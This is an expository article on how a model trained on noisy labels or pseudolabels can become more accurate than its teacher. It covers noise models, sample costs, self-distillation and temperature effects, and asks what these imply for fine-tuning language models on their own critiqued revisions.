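# Learning from noisy labels: how a student model can outperform its teacher, and whether this explains gains from training on self-revisions

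## Imperfect labels, teachers and students

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples that come with answers, called labels. For example, someone labels photographs of animals "cat" or "dog", and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. Labels are often wrong because people get tired, automatic rules fail, and the programs that now often supply labels make mistakes too. Research on noisy labels studies what a program learns from such examples.

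A model trained only to match noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. For example, if 20% of the training labels are wrong, the model may still be wrong only 5% of the time on a test with correct labels. These figures don't conflict, because the model is trained to match the noisy labels but tested against the correct ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction in its formal definition of successful learning, which requires a learner that draws its examples from a noisy source to produce a rule with a small error on examples from a clean one.

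If the program reproduced every mark, it too would be wrong 20% of the time. To be wrong only 5% of the time, it has to disagree with at least 15% of the marks, and mostly with wrong ones, even though the training data doesn't show which marks are wrong.

A label is the answer that comes with a training example. The teacher is whatever produces the labels: a person, a rule, a model, or a model instructed to criticise its own work. The student is the model that trains on them. A pseudolabel is a model's prediction used as a training target. Label noise is the difference between the labels and the true answers, and the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. A teacher who mislabels one photograph in five at random may have the same error rate as one who calls every small dog a cat, but the student is far more likely to avoid learning the random errors than the consistent one.

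The students of most interest here are language models, programs that have learned to continue text. Developers first pretrain such a model on a very large body of writing, from which it learns language and much general knowledge, but it does not yet consistently answer questions. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A saved copy of the model at any stage is called a checkpoint. For a language model, the label is a whole reply, and a question may have many good replies. An error rate of 20% then means that 20% of the replies would fail a test chosen by the experimenter, such as whether a careful reader finds the reply harmful.

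### Training on revisions, step by step

In one kind of training, the teacher is a language model that corrects itself. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and they acknowledge that earlier work on self-criticism came very close to it. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without asking people to label replies as harmful. Instead of using labels, they wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, which they say they picked in an ad hoc manner.

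The procedure starts with a prompt designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Bai and colleagues gave such prompts to a model they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. They had used only comparisons about helpfulness, so the model recommends an app for the job. This first answer is the draft. The same model then receives a pre-written instruction, based on one of the principles, to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, it writes that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. It then receives another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advises the user against the idea.

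A prompt with its revision has the same format as a prompt with its draft, so the cycle can run again on the revision with a newly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt. They then discarded the drafts and critiques and trained the student on prompts followed directly by revisions.

People had written 42,496 of the hostile prompts, and a model generated another 140,335. Each prompt had four revisions, for a total of about 730,000. To keep the student useful, Bai and colleagues added two unrevised replies from the helpful model for each of 135,296 ordinary requests. They trained the student on the whole collection once.

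One checkpoint wrote the revisions and a different one trained on them, which affects what anyone can conclude from this set-up. The helpful RLHF model wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions, while the student started from a pretrained checkpoint that had not gone through RLHF. The abstract's phrase "the original model" blurs this difference. The student therefore had to learn to behave like an assistant from the same data that taught it to be harmless, which is why that data included the plain helpful replies.

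Bai and colleagues describe the training set in their introduction as the final revisions, but in their account of the method as the revisions from all steps. The second description fits a later comparison, in which they trained separate students on revisions up to and including the first, second, third or fourth. Revision fine-tuning in the strict sense is one round of supervised training on prompts paired with final revisions. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, followed that recipe with about 10,000 training conversations and Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Bai and colleagues used, then trained it further on preferences.

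Labels from this process are visibly imperfect. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even where the revision improved on the draft. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision is already a refusal that describes theft as unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The fourth critique is that the talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the exchange doesn't involve any children, and the fourth revision no longer mentions the law. It is still a harmless and decent reply, but the change came from a false criticism. Zhang found a cruder fault in many of the final revisions, which ended in strings of repeated emojis.

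### Three meanings of "outperforms its teacher"

The claim that a student outperformed its teacher after revision fine-tuning can mean three things, some much more surprising than others.

It may mean that the student answers better than the model did before training. The useful comparison is with the drafts, which the helpful model wrote before any criticism. Beating the pretrained checkpoint would show little, since that checkpoint never learned to behave as an assistant.

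It may also mean that the student's answers are better than the average revision in its training set. This is the same puzzle as the one about noisy marks, except that the student learns from revisions instead of marks.

Outperforming the teacher may instead mean that the student's single-pass replies are better than those the teacher produces when it drafts, criticises and revises before answering. With four rounds of criticism and revision, the teacher generates nine texts for every reply, while the student generates one. A student that only matched the teacher would therefore be useful because it generates much less text, but it would not have outperformed the teacher.

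Some invented figures show how far apart these can be. Suppose a fixed judge marks every answer as acceptable or not, the prompts are of the same kind throughout, and the training set contains all four revisions for each prompt. The judge accepts 70% of the first revisions, 78% of the second, 82% of the third and 82% of the fourth, an average of 78%.

| Answers | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Drafts by the helpful model | 60% |
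| Average revision in the training set | 78% |
| Final revision, with the full procedure run on new prompts | 82% |
| Student, answering new prompts directly | 74% |

The student has improved on the drafts by 14 percentage points, so it would be true to report "self-improvement". But the student is worse than its training data, and even further below the procedure that produced the data. We don't need a theory of noisy labels to explain the 14-point gain, because the revisions were better than the drafts and the student learned most of the difference. Even a student that copied its labels exactly, including the bad ones, would have risen from 60% to 78%.

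Only a score above 78%, the average for the student's training labels, would need the kind of explanation that the wrongly marked photographs need. At 80% the student would beat its average label but still do worse than the full procedure, which scores 82%. If the training set contained only final revisions, both benchmarks would be 82%, unless the experimenters had removed bad revisions before training or tested on harder prompts. A published gain over the drafts, however large, therefore leaves open the more interesting question of whether the student outperformed its labels, until somebody also scores the revisions with the same judge and on comparable prompts.

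### Where the three literatures began

Work on random label errors goes back to the 1980s. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrated the problem with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and notes who was smuggling, but a search occasionally misses contraband or finds some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. In their model, each label flips independently with the same probability, which is below one half. The standard method at the time was to pick any rule that agreed with all the examples, but after a single wrong label there might be no such rule. Angluin and Laird instead picked the rule with the fewest disagreements. They proved that, given enough examples, this rule is very probably close to the true one, although finding it can take an impractical amount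 of computation.

That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Leslie Valiant, whose definition of learning Angluin and Laird used, had also considered errors that an adversary chooses to do the most damage, and in that case learning can tolerate only a very low error rate. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) accordingly describes random label noise as "relatively benign" among the standard kinds. If a critique prompt misfires on the same sort of question every time, its errors are not independent, even though no adversary chose them.

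Self-training, in which a model trains on pseudolabels made by an earlier version of itself, is older still. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. When a teacher confirms its detections, the machine converges to the best possible detector. When it learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to the best detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well. Scudder did not claim that the machine could outperform a teacher.

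Thirty years later Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, started from a teacher that could label very few examples. The task was to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "plant" as a living thing and "plant" as a factory. Among 7,538 occurrences of the word, he gave the first sense to those with "life" nearby and the second to those with "manufacturing" nearby. This labelled 82 and 106 cases respectively and left 98% unlabelled. A simple classifier trained on these cases found further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment", and labelled more of the text. Yarowsky added the labels the classifier was most confident in to the training set, retrained it, and repeated the process. Eventually the two seed words dropped from the top of the classifier's list of clues. A misleading seed word could even come to indicate the other sense,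 provided that most of the seeds were right. Accuracy across his tests exceeded 96%. Here the student does outperform its first teacher and can correct it, because language is redundant, with several agreeing clues around most occurrences of "plant".

Selecting confident labels, as Yarowsky did, is typical of self-training. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) remark that if the first classifier labels all the remaining data at once, the next one performs identically to it. Revision fine-tuning also labels everything at once, and it trains only once. The remark suggests that training on unrevised drafts would bring little improvement, so any new information has to come from the critique and the rewriting.

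The newest of the three literatures dates from 2023 and concerns a student that is more capable than its teacher from the outset. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, addresses the worry that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check. As a stand-in for that situation, the researchers fine-tuned large pretrained models on the labels of much smaller ones, and the large models were consistently more accurate than their teachers. Burns and colleagues had hoped the large models would do better than imitate the small ones, errors included, because a strong model may already have most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and need weak labels only to draw it out. They also note that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to handle than uniform random noise. Fine-tuning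 on self-revisions has the same difficulty, but its student is not stronger than its teacher. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the teacher was a helpful model that had itself begun as a pretrained model, then received more training and a critique prompt, so it was, if anything, ahead of the student.

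## Random label errors and why they can average out

If labelling errors are random, most photographs of similar dogs will still have the label "dog", and a student that gives similar photographs the same answer will label them all "dog". The standard models of label noise make different assumptions about what the errors depend on, so this averaging works better under some models than others.

### Four kinds of label noise

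Symmetric noise is the easiest kind to learn from. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. A typist who copies correct labels but occasionally hits a random key produces roughly this kind of noise. Angluin and Laird's example of the customs official is the two-class case.

Class-conditional noise has an error rate that depends on the true class. People often leave spam unreported but rarely report a friend's message as spam, so a filter that learns from their reports gets wrong labels much more often for spam than for genuine mail. With two classes, the usual condition for learning is that the two error rates add up to less than one. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* points out, this allows one of the rates to exceed one half. A filter can in principle learn even if people miss 55% of the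 spam, provided they misreport less than 45% of the genuine mail.

Under input-dependent noise, the error rate varies from one example to the next. A clerk who types up handwritten numbers misreads a scrawled 7 more often than a neat one. Massart noise is the more restrictive version, in which every input's error rate stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half, as long as inputs with rates near one half are rare.

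Adversarial noise comes from someone who chooses the errors, and the damage depends on what that person controls. Suppose a bribed moderator can label reviews as fake or genuine however he likes, but he receives only a random tenth of a site's restaurant reviews. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* shows that this noise is no harder to learn from than random flips, and that a student can still learn when such a moderator handles almost half of the reviews.

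An adversary who can replace the reviews themselves, as well as their labels, can do much more damage. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learning method can guarantee an error below ε if he tampers with a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, which is about 4.8% for a target of 5%. He needs only one rare type of input on which two candidate rules differ. He adds wrongly labelled copies of it until they are as common as the correctly labelled ones, and the data then look the same whichever rule is true.

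### The arithmetic of symmetric noise

For any fixed rule that assigns one of *K* classes to each input, the true error, *R*, is the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. Labels are wrong at the symmetric rate *e*. How often will the rule disagree with a noisy label?

On the inputs where the rule is right, a fraction 1 − *R*, it disagrees with the label only when the label is wrong, so with probability *e*. On the inputs where the rule is wrong, it disagrees unless the noise happens to produce the same wrong answer, which has probability *e*/(*K* − 1). Adding the two cases gives

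disagreement = (1 − *R*)*e* + *R*(1 − *e*/(*K* − 1)) = *e* + *R*(1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1)).

The noise adds *e* to every rule's disagreement and shrinks the differences between rules by the factor in the last bracket. While that factor is positive, a rule with a lower true error also disagrees less with the noisy labels, so the best rule is still the best. The factor is positive when *e* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for any scoring method in which a rule's penalties sum to a constant over all *K* possible labels. Counting mistakes qualifies because any answer is wrong for exactly *K* − 1 labels.

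Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and rabbits, and 60% of the labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 photographs of cats, about 400 are labelled "cat", 300 "dog" and 300 "rabbit". "Cat" is still the most common label, although the teacher is wrong more often than it is right. The bracket is 1 − 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.1, so a perfect student disagrees with 60% of the labels and a student with a true error of 20% disagrees with 62%. The difference is small, but the perfect student disagrees less, and with enough data a student could find the perfect rule. If all 600 wrong labels were "dog" instead, the student would learn to call cats dogs.

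*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can in principle reach the (*K* − 1)/*K* limit. The theorem applies to networks whose estimated class probabilities converge to the true frequencies of the noisy labels as the data grow. Symmetric noise pulls those frequencies closer together without changing their order, so the network's top answer converges to that of the best possible classifier, even if the noise rate is unknown. In simulations on two standard ten-class image datasets, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise came near 90%.

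Priebe and colleagues then made every wrong label the next class along, so that a mislabelled 3 was always a 4. The limit fell from 90% to 50%, because the right label now competed with a single wrong label that received all the errors. For class-conditional noise in general, Ghosh and colleagues require the right label to be more likely than any single wrong one. They also require that some rule available to the student makes no mistakes, a condition they call restrictive.

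The proof for input-dependent noise requires the same perfect rule. Without it, the proof gives only an upper bound on the student's error. With two classes, if the best available rule is wrong 2% of the time and noise reaches 40% on the hardest inputs, that bound is 10%.

### The price in data

The arithmetic so far assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, a worse rule can agree better with the labels by chance, and noise makes this more likely by shrinking the real differences in agreement between rules. For two classes, noise multiplies these differences by 1 − 2*e*. Random fluctuations in a measured frequency fall only with the square root of the sample size, so the number of examples needed to detect a difference grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². Compared with clean labels, this means 25 times as many examples at *e* = 0.4, 100 times as many at 0.45 and 2,500 times as many at 0.49.

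Angluin and Laird's guarantee, in the form that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* proves, is that a student will with probability at least 1 − δ find a rule with an error below ε if it has at least

2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*e*)²)

examples, where *N* is the number of rules it chooses from. For a million rules, a target error of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 15,300 examples when the noise is negligible and about 382,000 when 40% of the labels are wrong. These numbers are sufficient, and often fewer examples will do, but the multiplier of 25 is hard to avoid by simple means. One obvious alternative is to ask several people to label each example and take the majority answer. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) works out the total number of labels for this approach and finds the same factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)², with a slightly worse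 logarithmic term.

### When more data makes the student worse

Averaging does not help when most of the labels for a group of similar examples are wrong in the same way. Suppose small dogs make up 10% of the photographs, and the teacher labels 70% of them "cat" but labels everything else correctly. The teacher's error rate is then 7%. A student that recognises small dogs as a group and gives them their most common label will call all of them cats, so its error rate will be 10%, higher than the teacher's.

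If the teacher mislabels most photographs of small dogs, training on more of its labels makes the student more likely to learn the wrong answer. The chance that most of the labels are right is 22% with three photographs, 8% with 11, and less than one in 10,000 with 101.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* raises this problem for pseudolabels in particular, since a previously trained model may be systematically biased in some parts of its domain and wrong there more than half the time. An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt can exploit the same weakness by corrupting a majority of the labels in a few well-chosen places, which may be only a small fraction of all the labels.

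### Correcting for known error rates

Unequal error rates can lead a student to wrong answers even when most labels are right. If people miss 40% of the spam and misreport 10% of the genuine mail, then among messages of a type that is half spam, they will report only 35% as spam. A student that blocks a type of message only when at least 50% are reported will let too much spam through. According to a formula that Priebe and colleagues take from earlier work, these rates can raise a student's error to as much as four times the minimum.

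*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two remedies for two-class problems with known error rates. The simpler one is to move the threshold, in this case from 50% to 35%, or equivalently to penalise mistakes on the two labels differently during training.

The other remedy is to change the penalty for each example so that the noise cancels on average. With the rates above, a message reported as spam gets 1.8 times the penalty for a spam message, minus 0.8 times the penalty for a genuine one. An unreported message gets 1.2 times the penalty for a genuine message, minus 0.2 times the penalty for spam. People report 60% of true spam and leave 40%, so the average penalty for a true spam message is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1 times the spam penalty, and the genuine-mail terms cancel. Likewise, the average for genuine mail is 1 times the genuine-mail penalty,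 so on average the student trains as though every label were correct.

On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, these methods were still more than 88% accurate. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the error rates on held-out data in their experiments, so they didn't need to know them exactly. But the correction requires errors that depend only on the class. If a teacher mislabels only small dogs, it has an error rate for "dog", but correcting for that rate would not treat small dogs any differently from other dogs.

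The approach has since spread to language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies corrections of this type when the automatic checker used to reward a model's mathematics answers sometimes rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers of the time with symmetric noise close to its limit. In most earlier experiments, adding noise also reduced the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping every correctly labelled example and adding a chosen number of randomly labelled ones for each.

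On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the highest ratio tested was 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 by chance. A network with four convolutional layers still classified 91% of the test digits correctly, while a perceptron, the simplest network tested, reached about 40%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a much deeper network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, the true class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time with five random labels per clean one.

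They also tried biased noise, with 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST. They gradually increased the share of one wrong class until its label was as common as the right one. In some runs this class was the digit that networks most easily confuse with the true one, and in others it was the least confusable digit or a random choice. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the wrong label was almost as common as the right one. This agrees well with the theory that a student can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the right label is still the most common.

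The amount of data needed is also consistent with errors averaging out. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the noisy labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. The share of labels guaranteed to be clean fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. If the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that share, it should increase by a factor of about 21, close to the observed 23.

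Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how networks train. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the network in the direction that would have improved its answers on that batch. In a large batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust to label noise. But networks trained on clean labels always did better than those trained on the same number of noisy labels. The noise also never depended on the image, so the experiments don't show how the networks would have coped with a teacher that makes more mistakes on certain images.

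### Noisy labels in language-model fine-tuning

Language models start fine-tuning with a lot of relevant knowledge, so one might expect them to shrug off random errors more easily. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a test with three fairly small and old models. In one task the model judges whether a customer review is positive or negative, and the experimenters flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels. The table sets each model's accuracy beside the share of its training labels that were correct:

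| Correct training labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 70% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The models were more accurate than their noisy labels in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. The exception was Qwen2, which was less accurate than its labels at 40% noise, even though that is under the 50% limit for two classes. Below the limit, the information is still in the labels, but a particular model with a particular amount of training may not extract it. I wouldn't read much into any single figure, since Llama-2 supposedly did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none.

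In translation from English to French, the experimenters replaced correct translations with unrelated French sentences. At 40% noise, Llama-2's BLEU score fell only slightly, from 52.0 to 50.4. This makes sense because thousands of unrelated sentences have little in common, so no single wrong translation gets much support from the data. Noise hurt the models more on questions about a passage, even though the wrong answers were also random. Llama-2's score dropped from 85.7 to 73.9 at 40% noise, and to 52.2 at 30%.

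All of these errors were artificial. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues (2022) that BERT, an older language model, withstands artificial label noise but performs much worse when the errors are realistic and depend on the input. The recent results therefore extend Rolnick and colleagues' conclusion to language models, but its main restriction still applies.

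*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites a 2025 finding that Qwen models can learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals. If a model can improve when trained on incorrect feedback, then improvement after training on noisy feedback doesn't prove that the noise averaged out. The training may instead have drawn out an ability the model already had.

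### Sampling an answer or choosing the most probable one

The theory so far covers students that give one fixed answer to each input. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random. This difference strongly affects whether it can outperform its teacher.

Suppose a teacher answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time, gives one wrong answer 25% of the time and another 15%. Standard training pushes the student to match these frequencies. A perfectly trained student that samples from them will be right 60% of the time, the same as its teacher. If it instead always picks its most probable answer, it will always be right on this question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the student favors its more probable answers. At temperature 1, it samples from its original probabilities. At temperature 0.5, it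 first squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the right answer to 81%. Near zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version. It assumes unlimited data and a student that learns from several experts, each of whom labels an equal share of every type of input. A student that samples at temperature 1 matches the experts' average performance, so it can't beat the best one. At a low temperature, it takes something like a majority vote, which can beat every expert. This works even with a single expert, if that expert knows the right answer but sometimes makes a completely random choice. It also works if each expert is competent in one area and guesses elsewhere, because the guesses scatter while the competent answers agree.

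They tested this with chess, training networks with 50 million parameters on only the moves and results of human games from the website Lichess. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1,000 and 1,300 networks both reached a rating of around 1,500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give about 1,450 for the 1,000 network. Both figures put that network more than 400 points above the best players in its training data, but it exceeded them only at low temperatures. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning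 rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

The 1,500 network did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player with random errors added, but that a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. Stronger players may share their remaining mistakes, which a vote can't remove. Zhang and colleagues support this by showing that moves varied less in the 1,500 network's training data than in the other two sets. They could measure this only in positions that came up many times, which leaves out most of the middle game, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

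Unlike a human chess player, a teacher that is a language model can be run at a lower temperature. If the teacher writes its training answers at temperature 1 and the student is tested near zero, the student may do better only because of that difference. The teacher could have benefited from the same majority vote at the lower temperature, so a fair comparison must test both at the same setting.

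### When the errors come from a model

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to using this theory when the teacher is a model or a rule. Such a teacher's label is a fixed function of the input, not a correct label that some outside process may have corrupted. The teacher is therefore always right or always wrong on a given input, and can't be wrong on it 20% of the time. On this view, symmetric, class-conditional and Tsybakov noise are all the wrong models for such a teacher's errors. A sufficiently flexible student could learn the teacher's function exactly, including its errors.

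Their example is a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that classifies reviews by their individual words can put all its weight on those two. It will then reproduce every label and be no better than the teacher.

I think the objection is right, and simple counting shows how much it takes away. With two classes, let *B* be the fraction of inputs on which student and teacher are both wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

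disagreement = *R* + *e* − 2*B*.

If the student's errors are independent of the teacher's, *B* equals *R* times *e*, and the formula reduces to the earlier one, *e* + *R*(1 − 2*e*). This holds whether the teacher's errors came from a coin toss or a fixed rule. But if they follow a fixed rule, the student can learn to make the same errors. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of inputs. A perfect student disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a student that copies half of the teacher's errors and makes no others disagrees with only 10%. The less accurate student therefore scores better in training, and an exact copy of the teacher scores best because it matches every label.

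Averaging can still work if the student can't easily single out the inputs its teacher gets wrong. The teacher in Lang and colleagues' example labels "an incredible waste of money" positive. A student that responds to the overall meaning of a review will group it with other complaints, most of which have the right label, so the error is effectively random for that student. Lang and colleagues use this idea to derive error bounds based on how wrongly labelled inputs connect to correctly labelled neighbours.

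Some real randomness also remains if the teacher is a language model that samples its answers. The teacher can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. A student trained on enough of these answers can average out the bad ones, but not a mistake that the teacher makes on most attempts.

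## Why a student may not copy its teacher's errors

Most neural networks are flexible enough to reproduce every label their teacher gives them, including the wrong ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The classifiers learned the random labels perfectly, although their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. So a student that avoids its teacher's errors usually could have learned them. Many different rules fit the labels well, and whether the student copies the errors depends on which rule it learns in training.

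### Shared patterns before exceptions

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples. If some training labels are wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rises early in training and falls later, as the network starts to fit the errors.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 cat photographs, 900 as "cat" and 100 as "dog". In the usual training method, each example pulls the student towards its label with a force proportional to one minus the probability the student already gives that label. At the start the student gives both labels 50%, so the correct labels pull towards "cat" with a total force of 900 × 0.5 = 450, and the wrong ones pull towards "dog" with 100 × 0.5 = 50. All the photographs show whiskers and pointed ears, so these pulls act on the same parts of the network, and the student learns to associate those features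 with "cat". To learn that one particular photograph is labelled "dog", the student has to use details that only this photograph has, such as a blue chair in the corner, and only one example pulls it towards using them.

The advantage disappears as the network improves. Once it gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the correct labels pull with 900 × 0.1 = 90 and the wrong ones with 100 × 0.9 = 90. From then on, the network can fit the labels better only by using details of individual photographs to pick out the 100 mislabelled ones. If training stops around this point, the network still answers "cat" for all 1,000 photographs, but if it continues for long enough, the network memorises the wrong labels.

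*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) reports both phases on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network gave the true answer for a large share of the wrongly labelled images, but later it switched to the wrong labels. The paper's remedy is to keep a running average of the network's own predictions for each image and reward the network for agreeing with it. The network in effect becomes a second teacher for itself, and because the average still contains the better answers from the early phase, it offsets the growing influence of the wrong labels.

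### Retraining a model on its own predictions

In self-distillation, the student trains on the predictions of a teacher with the same architecture. The student has no extra capacity, so it is not obvious why it should ever do better than the teacher.

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied an idealised form of regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class. They proved that each round of self-distillation adds regularization, which is anything in training that favours simpler rules over rules that fit the labels more closely, such as a penalty on large coefficients. With each round, the model's predictions rely on fewer basic patterns. A few rounds can remove patterns that the first model picked up from noise, but too many also remove patterns that it needs.

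A linear model with two inputs can show this. Suppose a model predicts a flat's rent from its size and its distance from the nearest letterbox. Both inputs are measured as deviations from their averages. They are uncorrelated, with a variance of 9 for size and 1 for distance. The true rent depends only on size, with a coefficient of 1. The teacher trained on a few flats with noisy rents. It has the right coefficient for size but, by chance, a coefficient of 2 for distance, which should be 0. Its mean squared error is 1 × 2² = 4.

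The student trains on the teacher's predictions for a very large number of new flats. It minimises its mean squared disagreement with the teacher plus the sum of its own squared coefficients, a method called ridge regression. For an input with variance *v* and a teacher's coefficient *t*, the student chooses the *b* that minimises

*v*(*b* − *t*)² + *b*², which gives *b* = *t* × *v*/(*v* + 1).

The student therefore keeps 9/10 of the size coefficient and only 1/2 of the letterbox coefficient. Flats differ little in their distance from a letterbox, so the student can shrink that coefficient without disagreeing much with its teacher. If each student then becomes the teacher of the next one, the coefficients develop as follows:

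| Rounds of retraining | Size coefficient | Letterbox coefficient | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first teacher) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 4.24 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. By the third round, the damage to the size coefficient outweighs the benefit, and after 11 rounds the student is worse than the first teacher. A heavier penalty can partly replace extra rounds. The best single round uses a penalty about 2.2 times as heavy and reaches an error of 0.74, which is still worse than two rounds with the lighter penalty.

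The student improves only because the teacher's error is in the letterbox coefficient. Suppose instead that the teacher correctly ignores the letterbox but underestimates the effect of size, with a coefficient of 0.8. Its error is 9 × 0.2² = 0.36. One round of retraining lowers the coefficient to 0.72 and almost doubles the error, to 0.71. The teacher's predictions don't show which coefficient is wrong. Retraining shrinks both, which helps if the errors are mostly in directions in which the inputs vary little.

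Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, studied students that train on a mixture of the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ, and the original noisy labels, with weight 1 − ξ. They proved that for regularized linear regression with a lot of label noise, the best ξ is greater than one. The original labels then have a negative weight, so training pushes the student away from them. Values above one also worked better in experiments on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. For a two-class problem, they also worked out the range of noise rates in which the student is more accurate than its teacher.

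Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish this kind of self-distillation from their own set-up in two ways. In self-distillation, the teacher labels its own training examples, and the student can still use the original labels. In their set-up, the teacher labels new inputs, and the student receives only the teacher's labels. Revision fine-tuning is closer to their set-up, since nobody supplies a correct reply for the student to train on.

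### A teacher with too little regularization

In the rent example, the student had a penalty and the teacher apparently had none, since a penalty would have shrunk the teacher's letterbox coefficient. Moniri and Hassani worked out when such a difference lets the student outperform the teacher. Both of their models use ridge regression on *d* inputs, each with variance 1. The teacher trains on *n* labelled examples whose noise has variance σ². The squares of the true coefficients add up to about 1, and the results hold in the limit where *d* and the numbers of examples grow in proportion.

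The best penalty for the teacher is then σ²*d*/*n*, which is 0.5 for, say, 500 inputs (*d*), 1,000 labelled examples (*n*) and a noise variance (σ²) of 1. In this example, if the teacher's penalty is 0.5 or higher, no student can have a lower error than the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is lower, the result also depends on how many examples the teacher labels for the student. With more than 500, the student is better than the teacher as long as its own penalty is small enough. With fewer than 500, the student's penalty has to be within a certain range, and in some settings no penalty works.

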